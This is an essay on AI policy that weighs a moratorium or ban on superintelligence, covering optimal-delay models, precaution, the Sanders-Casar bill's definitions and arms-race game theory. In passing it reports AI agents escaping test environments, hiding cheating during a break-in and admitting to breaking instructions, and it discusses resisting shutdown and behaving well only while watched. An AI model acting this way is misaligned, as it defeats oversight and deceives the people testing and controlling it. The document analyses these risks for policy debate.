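| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay | Risk when people finally build |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 38% |
| 5% | 3.5 years | 32% |
| 10% | 6.8 years | 19% |
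| 50% | 3.5 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, or in which life after success is better as well as longer. These change the delays, but seldom make them very long unless the initial risk is very high. In the model, never building is best only if the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it.

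The results depend mostly on two of the assumptions, one of which is the death rate. A rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.75 per cent of people die each year. Carlsmith uses the lower figure in his reply to Bostrom in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Putting it into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay in the 10 per cent row from about 7 years to more than 17. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay lies between those two figures.

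The other assumption is that only people now alive count. Bostrom states this in his subtitle and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that he presents some conclusions, such as the comparison with surgery, as though they did not depend on this assumption. The reply was that governments decide on an even narrower basis, since voters care little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. That may be true, but it does not show that governments should decide this way. The mathematician Olle Häggström is among the people whose lives Bostrom's model is meant to lengthen, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

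If future generations count, the main drawback of waiting is the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent a century. Waiting is then worthwhile for as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. If only the deaths of present people matter, the threshold is a little under 1 point a year. He thinks safety research could easily achieve either reduction for at least a few years.

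Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) shows how much difference this makes. It weighs the risk from superintelligence against the risk that builds up while humanity waits for it. If a safe superintelligence would remove all other threats to civilisation, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 38 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 35 years, until that risk is just under 1 per cent. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same figures gave a delay of 7 years. Binder was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more.

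On all these models, a high risk that research can reduce supports "not yet" much better than "never". It also makes the ability to stop valuable, even to people who think they probably won't need it. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes". He argues that anyone who admits that humanity might have to slow down to survive, but opposes every way of doing so, is in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary.

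Bostrom suggests moving quickly until someone has a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. In Scenario 1, pausing at that point is risky because it works only if people can safely contain the finished system while they test it. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from restricted test environments. If a superintelligent agent could do the same, building it would be as dangerous as deploying it.

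### How safe is safe enough?

Building could be reasonable despite both defaults if researchers first learned to make superintelligent agents that did not seek power, but they have not done so yet. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), believes that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

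It will be hard to tell when the problem has been solved. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. If the results are independent, it will pass ten tests in a row about 35 per cent of the time. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Better tests might, but an agent that recognised it was being tested could pass by behaving well until the test was over.

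A system that is safe when people switch it on also has to stay safe. In answering critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are considering the chance of an alignment failure over thousands of years. A yearly failure rate of 0.1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a thousand years.

Some supporters of a halt would therefore lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming scientific consensus. Carlsmith thinks this standard is too strict, because other dangers continue while people wait for certainty. In his view, people should keep waiting only while another year of research would reduce the total danger. This is the right test in principle, but nobody can measure these dangers well, and a company that wants to launch will be tempted to estimate them in its own favour.

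Carlsmith's practical proposal deals with part of that problem. Companies would need permission for each major step in capability, instead of facing one long pause followed by unrestricted development. To get permission, they would have to show a neutral body evidence at least as detailed as regulators now demand for nuclear power stations and airliners. The standard of proof could then rise with the power of the system, and a mistake at an early step would be easier to survive.

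### Precaution

Decision-makers can apply the precautionary principle without estimating *b*. Roughly, the principle is that they should avoid any policy with a significant chance of very serious harm, even if the policy would probably do a great deal of good. Human extinction is as serious as harm can be, so the principle seems to forbid building transformative AI in Scenario 1.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that whether the precautionary principle rules out building such AI depends on whether one applies it to single decisions or to a series of them. Suppose that every new model is slightly more capable than the last and adds a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. No single release looks reckless, and each may bring benefits, but a hundred of them add up to a risk of nearly 10 per cent. The principle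 would then permit every release in a series that it would forbid as a whole. Vredenburgh thinks the principle does not settle which way to apply it, and she expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

Her objection is strong when risk builds up gradually, and weaker in Katzke's scenario, where one decision to build a superintelligent agent might carry most of the danger. But developers may not know which decision that is until afterwards, so a cautious government would need a rule that covers the whole series of decisions.

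Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* describes a different objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He suspects that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they focus on the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they give up by forbidding it. If a superintelligence could save lives by curing most diseases, a permanent ban would also do very serious harm, and the principle would seem to forbid both building it and not building it.

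A more modest rule avoids this difficulty. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, says that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. People can use this rule to decide which dangers to investigate, but not what to do about them. It refutes the claim that a 5 per cent risk of extinction is too small to matter, but it does not justify a ban.

The writer Max More objects to precautionary regulation because it stops people from learning by trial and error. *The rise of AI* (2023) replies that this is a good argument where failures are local. If a faulty product injures some of its users, the manufacturer can improve the next version, but nobody learns from a failure that ruins everyone. The reply supports strict rules for systems that might overpower humanity, though it also implies that regulators should leave people free to experiment with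 other systems.

### Other strategies for the same danger

Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for a lasting state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, together with a plausible way of getting there. Negligible is a demanding standard. It means that the arrangement should be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years, without locking humanity into a future it would regret. A moratorium is one such theory. People who accept both of Katzke's premises could instead choose one of these:

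| Strategy | What has to go right | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI Leviathan | The first builder keeps control of its AI and uses it to stop all others | The AI escapes control, or its owner becomes a tyrant |
| Defensive acceleration | Defences improve faster than the means of attack, including attack by AI agents | One powerful agent gets through |
| Cooperative development | Governments hold developers to common safety standards until someone can build aligned AI | Researchers do not solve alignment in time |

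The idea of an AI Leviathan has a precedent. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to force other countries to disarm, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Albert Einstein considered such a policy and rejected it.

In Scenario 1, the AI that is supposed to prevent catastrophe is also the most likely cause of one. If survival is all that matters and a failed moratorium would end in catastrophe, a Leviathan is the better choice only when it is more likely to stay under control than a moratorium is to succeed. With a 38 per cent risk of losing control, people should prefer the Leviathan if they give a moratorium less than a 62 per cent chance of success. With Katzke's figure of 95 per cent, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Many people who think a moratorium is hopeless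 could therefore accept most of the case against building and still want their own side to build first.

That comparison leaves out how others would react. Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) warn that rival states might take extreme action to prevent American AI if they saw it as a severe enough threat, even if the United States could never have gained the power they feared. A Leviathan that worked would also leave one government or company in charge of the world, perhaps permanently. Grace (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, 2022) remarks that if you fear a machine that will seize control of the world, not building it is at least as obvious a response as racing to build a better one.

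Defensive acceleration, a term coined by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, means developing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. Better computer security and faster vaccine production would be useful in any scenario, and the strategy is close to what Katzke recommends for Scenario 2. In Scenario 1, however, the most capable tools for building defences would themselves be power-seeking agents. Less capable AI could still help, but the defences it designed might have to hold against a far more intelligent system. Defensive acceleration therefore works better during a moratorium than instead of one.

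Cooperative development keeps more of the benefits of AI and concentrates less power than the other strategies. It could also turn into a moratorium if governments kept tightening their standards. By contrast, a country that had tried to dominate the world would struggle to regain its rivals' trust. But cooperative development assumes that people can change the default before anyone builds a superintelligence.

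Whether they can depends on how difficult alignment is and how much time remains. If alignment is fairly easy and superintelligence is decades away, cooperative development looks best. If alignment is easy but superintelligence is close, there is a stronger case for letting one trustworthy country or alliance lead. If alignment is close to impossible, it hardly matters who builds first, and halting development is the only adequate strategy. Katzke's two questions don't distinguish between these cases, because they are about what happens when nobody makes a special effort, while the choice of strategy depends on how much a special effort would achieve. His conclusion therefore needs at least one more premise, either that nobody can make transformative AI safe in the time available or that nobody should rely on doing so.

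### A moratorium that half succeeds

Even if a complete moratorium would be the best outcome, pursuing one could be a mistake. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Scrupulous developers might stop while others carried on in secret or in less cooperative countries. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one when they needed it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended.

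A stricter moratorium would avoid some of these problems but make others worse. Tighter global enforcement raises the risk that a pause becomes permanent or that the enforcers become oppressive. Bostrom finds it less risky for a single developer with a clear lead to slow down voluntarily, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are now only months apart, so there is little lead to give up. Carlsmith worries most that restraint might concentrate power and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states.

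Whether a moratorium that stops only some developers is worse than none depends on how much it delays the others. Suppose that a careful developer is about to build a superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a moratorium stops this developer but not a careless one whose system would carry a 40 per cent risk. If the careless developer finishes when the careful one would have, the moratorium has doubled the risk. If the moratorium also slows the careless developer down, and safety research that everyone can use cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, a delay of about six and a half years would bring the risk back to 20 per cent, and a longer delay would reduce it further.

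Bostrom does not claim to have shown that a pause would do more harm than good. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could help a great deal, because the first few years of extra research are likely to be the most valuable. Whether a pause does more good or harm could depend on the details of its rules. Bostrom warns, for example, that a moratorium that exempts national security might move the work from companies to armies, which would be more secretive and more interested in weapons.

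## What exactly would not be built

A government that wants to forbid dangerous AI must first define which systems the ban covers. The term "transformative AI" is little help, because developers need a rule they can apply before they start building, and the term describes effects on society that nobody can observe until a system has been in use for some time. Lawmakers could instead define the banned systems by their capabilities, by a combination of traits, by the computing power used to train them, or by their behavior.

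### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that uses three of these methods, all but the combination of traits. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence by two tests. A system meets the performance test if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the disempowerment test if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying a system that meets either test. The ban has no end date, though a later Congress could repeal it.

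The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.

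The pause would end when officials were ready, whether or not researchers had learned to make AI safe. An efficient government might lift it within a year, while a dispute over appointments could prolong it indefinitely. Once the pause ended, safety would depend on how strictly the department granted charters.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's earlier outline of the bill, would also have the department monitor leading systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. But an agent that can write and run software can probably interfere with its own off switch, so removing that capability might remove much of what makes the agent useful. Training can more easily change the agent's inclination to interfere. The department would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence,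 though in Scenario 1 destroying it might already be impossible.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Under the outline, companies could also face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who considers existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

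### What the definitions would cover

The performance test does not specify whose performance is the standard. The leading models of late 2026 probably already outperform an average adult at most work done on a computer, since very few people can program, translate, prove theorems and answer medical questions as well as these models can. In most fields they probably do not outperform the best specialist, and they still lag at tasks that require judgement. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is much more demanding than either standard.

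The sponsors' outline had set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, notes that OpenAI's president had just declared that we are in the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people in most domains. If he was right, the outline would have outlawed AI that already existed.

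AlphaFold passes easily, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins and its training took a small fraction of 10²⁵ operations. A similar tool for designing new proteins might still be banned. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. A narrow protein design tool could help to design biological weapons without being anything like a superintelligence.

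Several of today's general agents have the other precursors. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating when they broke into Hugging Face, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection is strong if the precursors would themselves be illegal, as Casar's remarks suggest. It is much weaker if the department would only use them to decide where to look, which fits Stan's description of self-modification as a warning sign. The bill should make clear which is meant, because it threatens people with prison.

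The disempowerment test is a much better fit for the case against building, because it is defined by the outcome the argument is about. Current systems almost certainly fall outside it, given METR's judgement that their limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low. But nobody can safely test for disempowerment directly, so evaluators test separate skills, such as hacking or persuasion, and then guess whether together they would be enough to disempower people. The answer also depends on the world's defences, so a system could become illegal because computer security had got worse.

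The test depends only on what a system could do, so it would forbid even a superintelligence that researchers had somehow proved to be obedient. Katzke's argument does not support this part of the ban, because he objects to agents that seek power by default. A supporter could instead argue that nobody should own a machine capable of disempowering everyone else.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

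The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would forbid AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as this combination. Autonomy means independence of action, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Systems that lack at least one of these traits would be allowed. For example, a protein model may be highly intelligent but narrow, a chatbot may be intelligent and general but need a person to direct it, and a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive.

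Aguirre's line is close to the argument for Scenario 1, because autonomy is roughly what this debate calls agency. His line would permit Bengio's Scientist AI at any level of intelligence, and he expects such "Tool AI" to transform medicine and science. But he would stop at systems that match top human ability, short of superintelligence. When he wrote in March 2025, AI systems lagged most in autonomy, but agents that can finish a week's programming unaided have since closed much of that gap.

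The weak point of banning agents but allowing tools is that a customer could easily turn a legal tool into an agent. The phrase "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's outline would close this loophole, but it would also outlaw most of the tools that Aguirre wants to keep. He instead asks engineers to make tools controllable in proportion to their capability, which is a sensible aim, but there is not yet a technique for achieving it.

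Besides the definition, he proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. Developers of systems with all three traits would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken every reasonable care, while developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from it. The most dangerous systems would also need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them. Strict liability gives companies a reason to build tools instead of agents, but it can't deter them from risking a catastrophe if nobody would be left to sue.

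### Computing power

A limit on training operations is the only one of these lines that a developer can check with a calculator. For a typical language model,

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion values, trained on 17 trillion fragments, takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the bill's limit. The developer knows both numbers before training starts, and whoever rents out the chips can make a good estimate.

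The limit is low by the standards of 2026. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the limit, so the pause would cover practically every leading general model. It would also cover harmless models that need a lot of computation, perhaps for forecasting the weather. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training, so a dangerous model could stay under the limit, and this problem grows every year. A model can also improve its answers by computing for longer after training, which is one reason Aguirre wants to cap the computation used to run models as well.

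### Conduct

A rule based on conduct would forbid systems that resist shutdown, deceive their operators or break out of test environments. It requires no theory of intelligence, and it would cover reckless agents like those of 2026. But someone would have to build a system before anyone could see whether it breaks the rule.

The rule also has to set a limit on misconduct. In Biyani and colleagues' experiments, most models sometimes failed to stop, so a rule against any resistance would ban most of them. If the law instead allowed one failure in 1,000 trials, an inspector would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model met the standard. Even then, an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity to resist would pass.

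The four lines give very different results for the same systems:

| System | Beats people in most domains | Has all three of Aguirre's traits | Took over 10²⁵ operations | Misbehaves in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No | No |
| Leading agent of late 2026 | Depends on which people | Nearly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Superhuman Scientist AI | Yes | No | Probably | Not if it works as designed |
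| Superintelligent agent biding its time | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Superintelligent agent that was cheap to train | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Lawmakers can combine a computing-power threshold with tests of what a system can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would use computing power to decide which developers must submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testers would then assess whether a system could act alone for long periods, match human cognition across most domains or modify itself to escape control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A harmless weather model above the threshold would have to be tested but could pass. The bill would still miss a superintelligence trained with too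 little computing power to require testing.

### Moratorium, pause and slowdown

People often use "pause" for any restraint on AI, but three policies with different purposes go by that name.

| Policy | Purpose | Length | Agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | To keep a dangerous kind of AI from existing | No fixed end | All countries able to build it, eventually |
| Pause | To gain time for a particular task, such as writing rules | Until a date or event | One country or a few companies can start |
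| Slowdown | To leave time for safety work at each step | As long as development continues | None for a single leader, a treaty for more |

The 2023 open letter on AI asked companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both appeals. The AI Futures Project prefers a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence. Axios reports that these companies would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces.

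The Sanders-Casar bill combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The ban would be national at first, so it is not yet a moratorium in the sense used here, although the bill would have the government seek international agreements. It helps to keep these parts separate because someone can accept one and reject another. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long wanted an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Someone who shares his worry about permanence could still support the 2025 appeal, which sets conditions for ending the prohibition. Aguirre also leaves room for humanity to build more powerful systems later, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

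### Between transformative and superintelligent AI

Katzke advises against building transformative AI. By Karnofsky's tests it probably doesn't exist yet, since AI cannot replace human scientists or most other workers, but some people would say that it does. If it did, nobody could follow the advice as Katzke worded it, and the fact that humans are still in control would show that AI can be transformative without causing a catastrophe. His reasons would still apply to any agent capable of overpowering humanity, so one could then argue for keeping existing systems, preferably as tools, and not building superintelligent successors.

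That line cannot be just below superintelligence. Aguirre warns that once AI systems are as good at AI research as people are, they will probably set off a runaway increase in capability. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. Imagine a scale on which AI becomes able to overpower humanity at 100 points. Each generation of models scores about 20 points more than the last, but predictions can be off by 15. A company whose best model scores 70 would expect the next to score 90, but could get 105. To be safe, it would have to stop at 65, because the next model could reach 100.

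A ban aimed only at superintelligence would also stop some less capable systems, many of which might be transformative. If people could predict and measure AI's abilities better, the ban could set a higher capability threshold and stop fewer of these systems.

### Is the concept too vague to legislate?

Experts disagree about what superintelligence is, and a prison sentence should not depend on how they settle it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. According to the Resistbot petition, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent.

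His reply justifies regulation better than it justifies prison. A stronger reply is that the offence doesn't have to be "building a superintelligence". Nuclear law controls enriched uranium by quantity and degree of enrichment, long before anyone has a bomb. An AI law could likewise make it a crime to train a model above a published computing limit without a licence, and let experts decide who gets one. A developer would know in advance whether a project needed a licence, even if nobody could say whether the result would be superintelligent.

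This solves the problem of fair warning, but the experts would still need a standard, and they would have a great deal of power over a valuable industry. Uranium doesn't become easier to turn into a bomb when someone publishes a paper, but better algorithms reduce the computing needed to build a dangerous AI. The department would have to keep lowering its computing limit, and each reduction would bring more harmless projects under its control.

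## The objection that rivals will build it anyway

A national ban binds only developers subject to that nation's law. If the United States stops and China continues, the world may still get a superintelligent agent, and Americans will have lost any say in how it turns out. A single company that stops has the same problem with its competitors. Someone can therefore accept the whole case against building transformative AI and still doubt that one side's restraint would keep it from being built.

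The stakes make the objection hard to dismiss. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Katzke and Futerman, expects countries with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that he also finds hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". For companies, the stakes are financial. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40 per cent of the stock market to it.

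People who make this objection usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Promises are useless here, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, but will race if it expects the other to race. Restraint is possible if each side is confident enough that the other will hold back.

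### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

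Suppose that the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take no risk at all. But if each of those two teams learns its own skill, the risk rises from zero to 56 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate. If both teams' skills are public, the risk is 42 per cent, because the leader takes fewer precautions when the other team is close behind.

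The teams in this model choose how careful to be, but they can't choose not to build. The model therefore explains why a race would be dangerous, but not why anyone would have to join it.

### The unilateralist's curse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with no enmity between them take every precaution. But even if every developer wants only the common good, someone may still build a dangerous system by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers cases where any one of several agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step would do good. The agent who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much.

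Suppose ten developers could each build a superintelligence that would be catastrophic, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer builds one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage agents from acting alone. A developer following this principle would treat the other nine developers' refusal as a sign that they had seen a danger it had missed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to agents who allow for their own fallibility. If each developer demanded enough extra evidence to cut its chance of error to 1 per cent, the chance that any of them would build would fall to about 10 per cent.

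*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Inventors do often help the world by ignoring the majority, but they have done so with inventions whose failures people could survive. When one mistake could be final, the curse is a good reason to have a binding rule instead of relying on each developer's judgement, so it supports a moratorium at least as much as it supports doubts about one.

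### When racing pays whatever the rival does

At the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled when two countries racing to build AGI would face a prisoner's dilemma (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In their model, each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

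When its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. If *c* is less than 2, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If *c* is more than 2, mutual caution is stable as well as mutual racing, so the countries are in a coordination game, of which the trust dilemma is one kind.

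Once its rival accelerates, a country in this model always does better by accelerating too. Both countries already face the full cost *c*, so a country that holds back bears the same danger with less chance of winning. This is the clearest form of the objection, but it depends on a second racer adding nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if two racers were more dangerous than one.

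The RAND researchers also consider countries that choose their pace repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. A country that cheats can then expect the other to retaliate, so caution is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI is close, there is little time left to retaliate, and the choice is almost a one-time decision. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange early than late. However, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

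Both choices in Abraham and colleagues' model end with somebody building AGI. The baseline pace is closer to a slowdown than a moratorium, and the model cannot show whether countries would agree to build nothing.

### What became of companies' promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

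In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

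Anthropic (2026) also had reasons besides competition for replacing its old policy. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It doubted that a single company could meet the strictest security requirements, and it found the political climate hostile to regulation. Williams and Freund also report a worry that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission might have forced it to stop.

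The promise had also been weaker than it looked, because from 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

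Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Under the policy, the company will also delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to promise to be careful once everyone else is, because it would do better by racing even then. Anthropic's conditions are those of a player in a trust dilemma. This is only weak evidence about its real preferences, however, since Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and the promise requires little of it until everyone else is careful.

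One law can bind every company in a country, so none has to trust the others. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Williams and Freund argued soon after the change of policy that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI employees who signed a petition in July for a slower pace, said publicly that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. Among companies, then, the objection is mostly an argument for regulation. It is much harder to answer when the rivals are countries, which lack that remedy.

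### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

The strategic case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

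One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. Nuclear powers rarely attack one another because the victim could retaliate, but a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage would have to undermine that deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The racing state would be safe from attack only if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. But rivals who did not grasp what it meant would not be racing, and so large a project would be hard to hide. If the rivals expected to win, the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

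A state that escaped attack might still lose control of the system it built. Rivals can keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control, and a system powerful enough to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that owns it.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They could stage a coup that no court or parliament could stop. An American victory in the race might therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

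If these dangers are serious, both states would rather that nobody built superintelligence, and the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs to each state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

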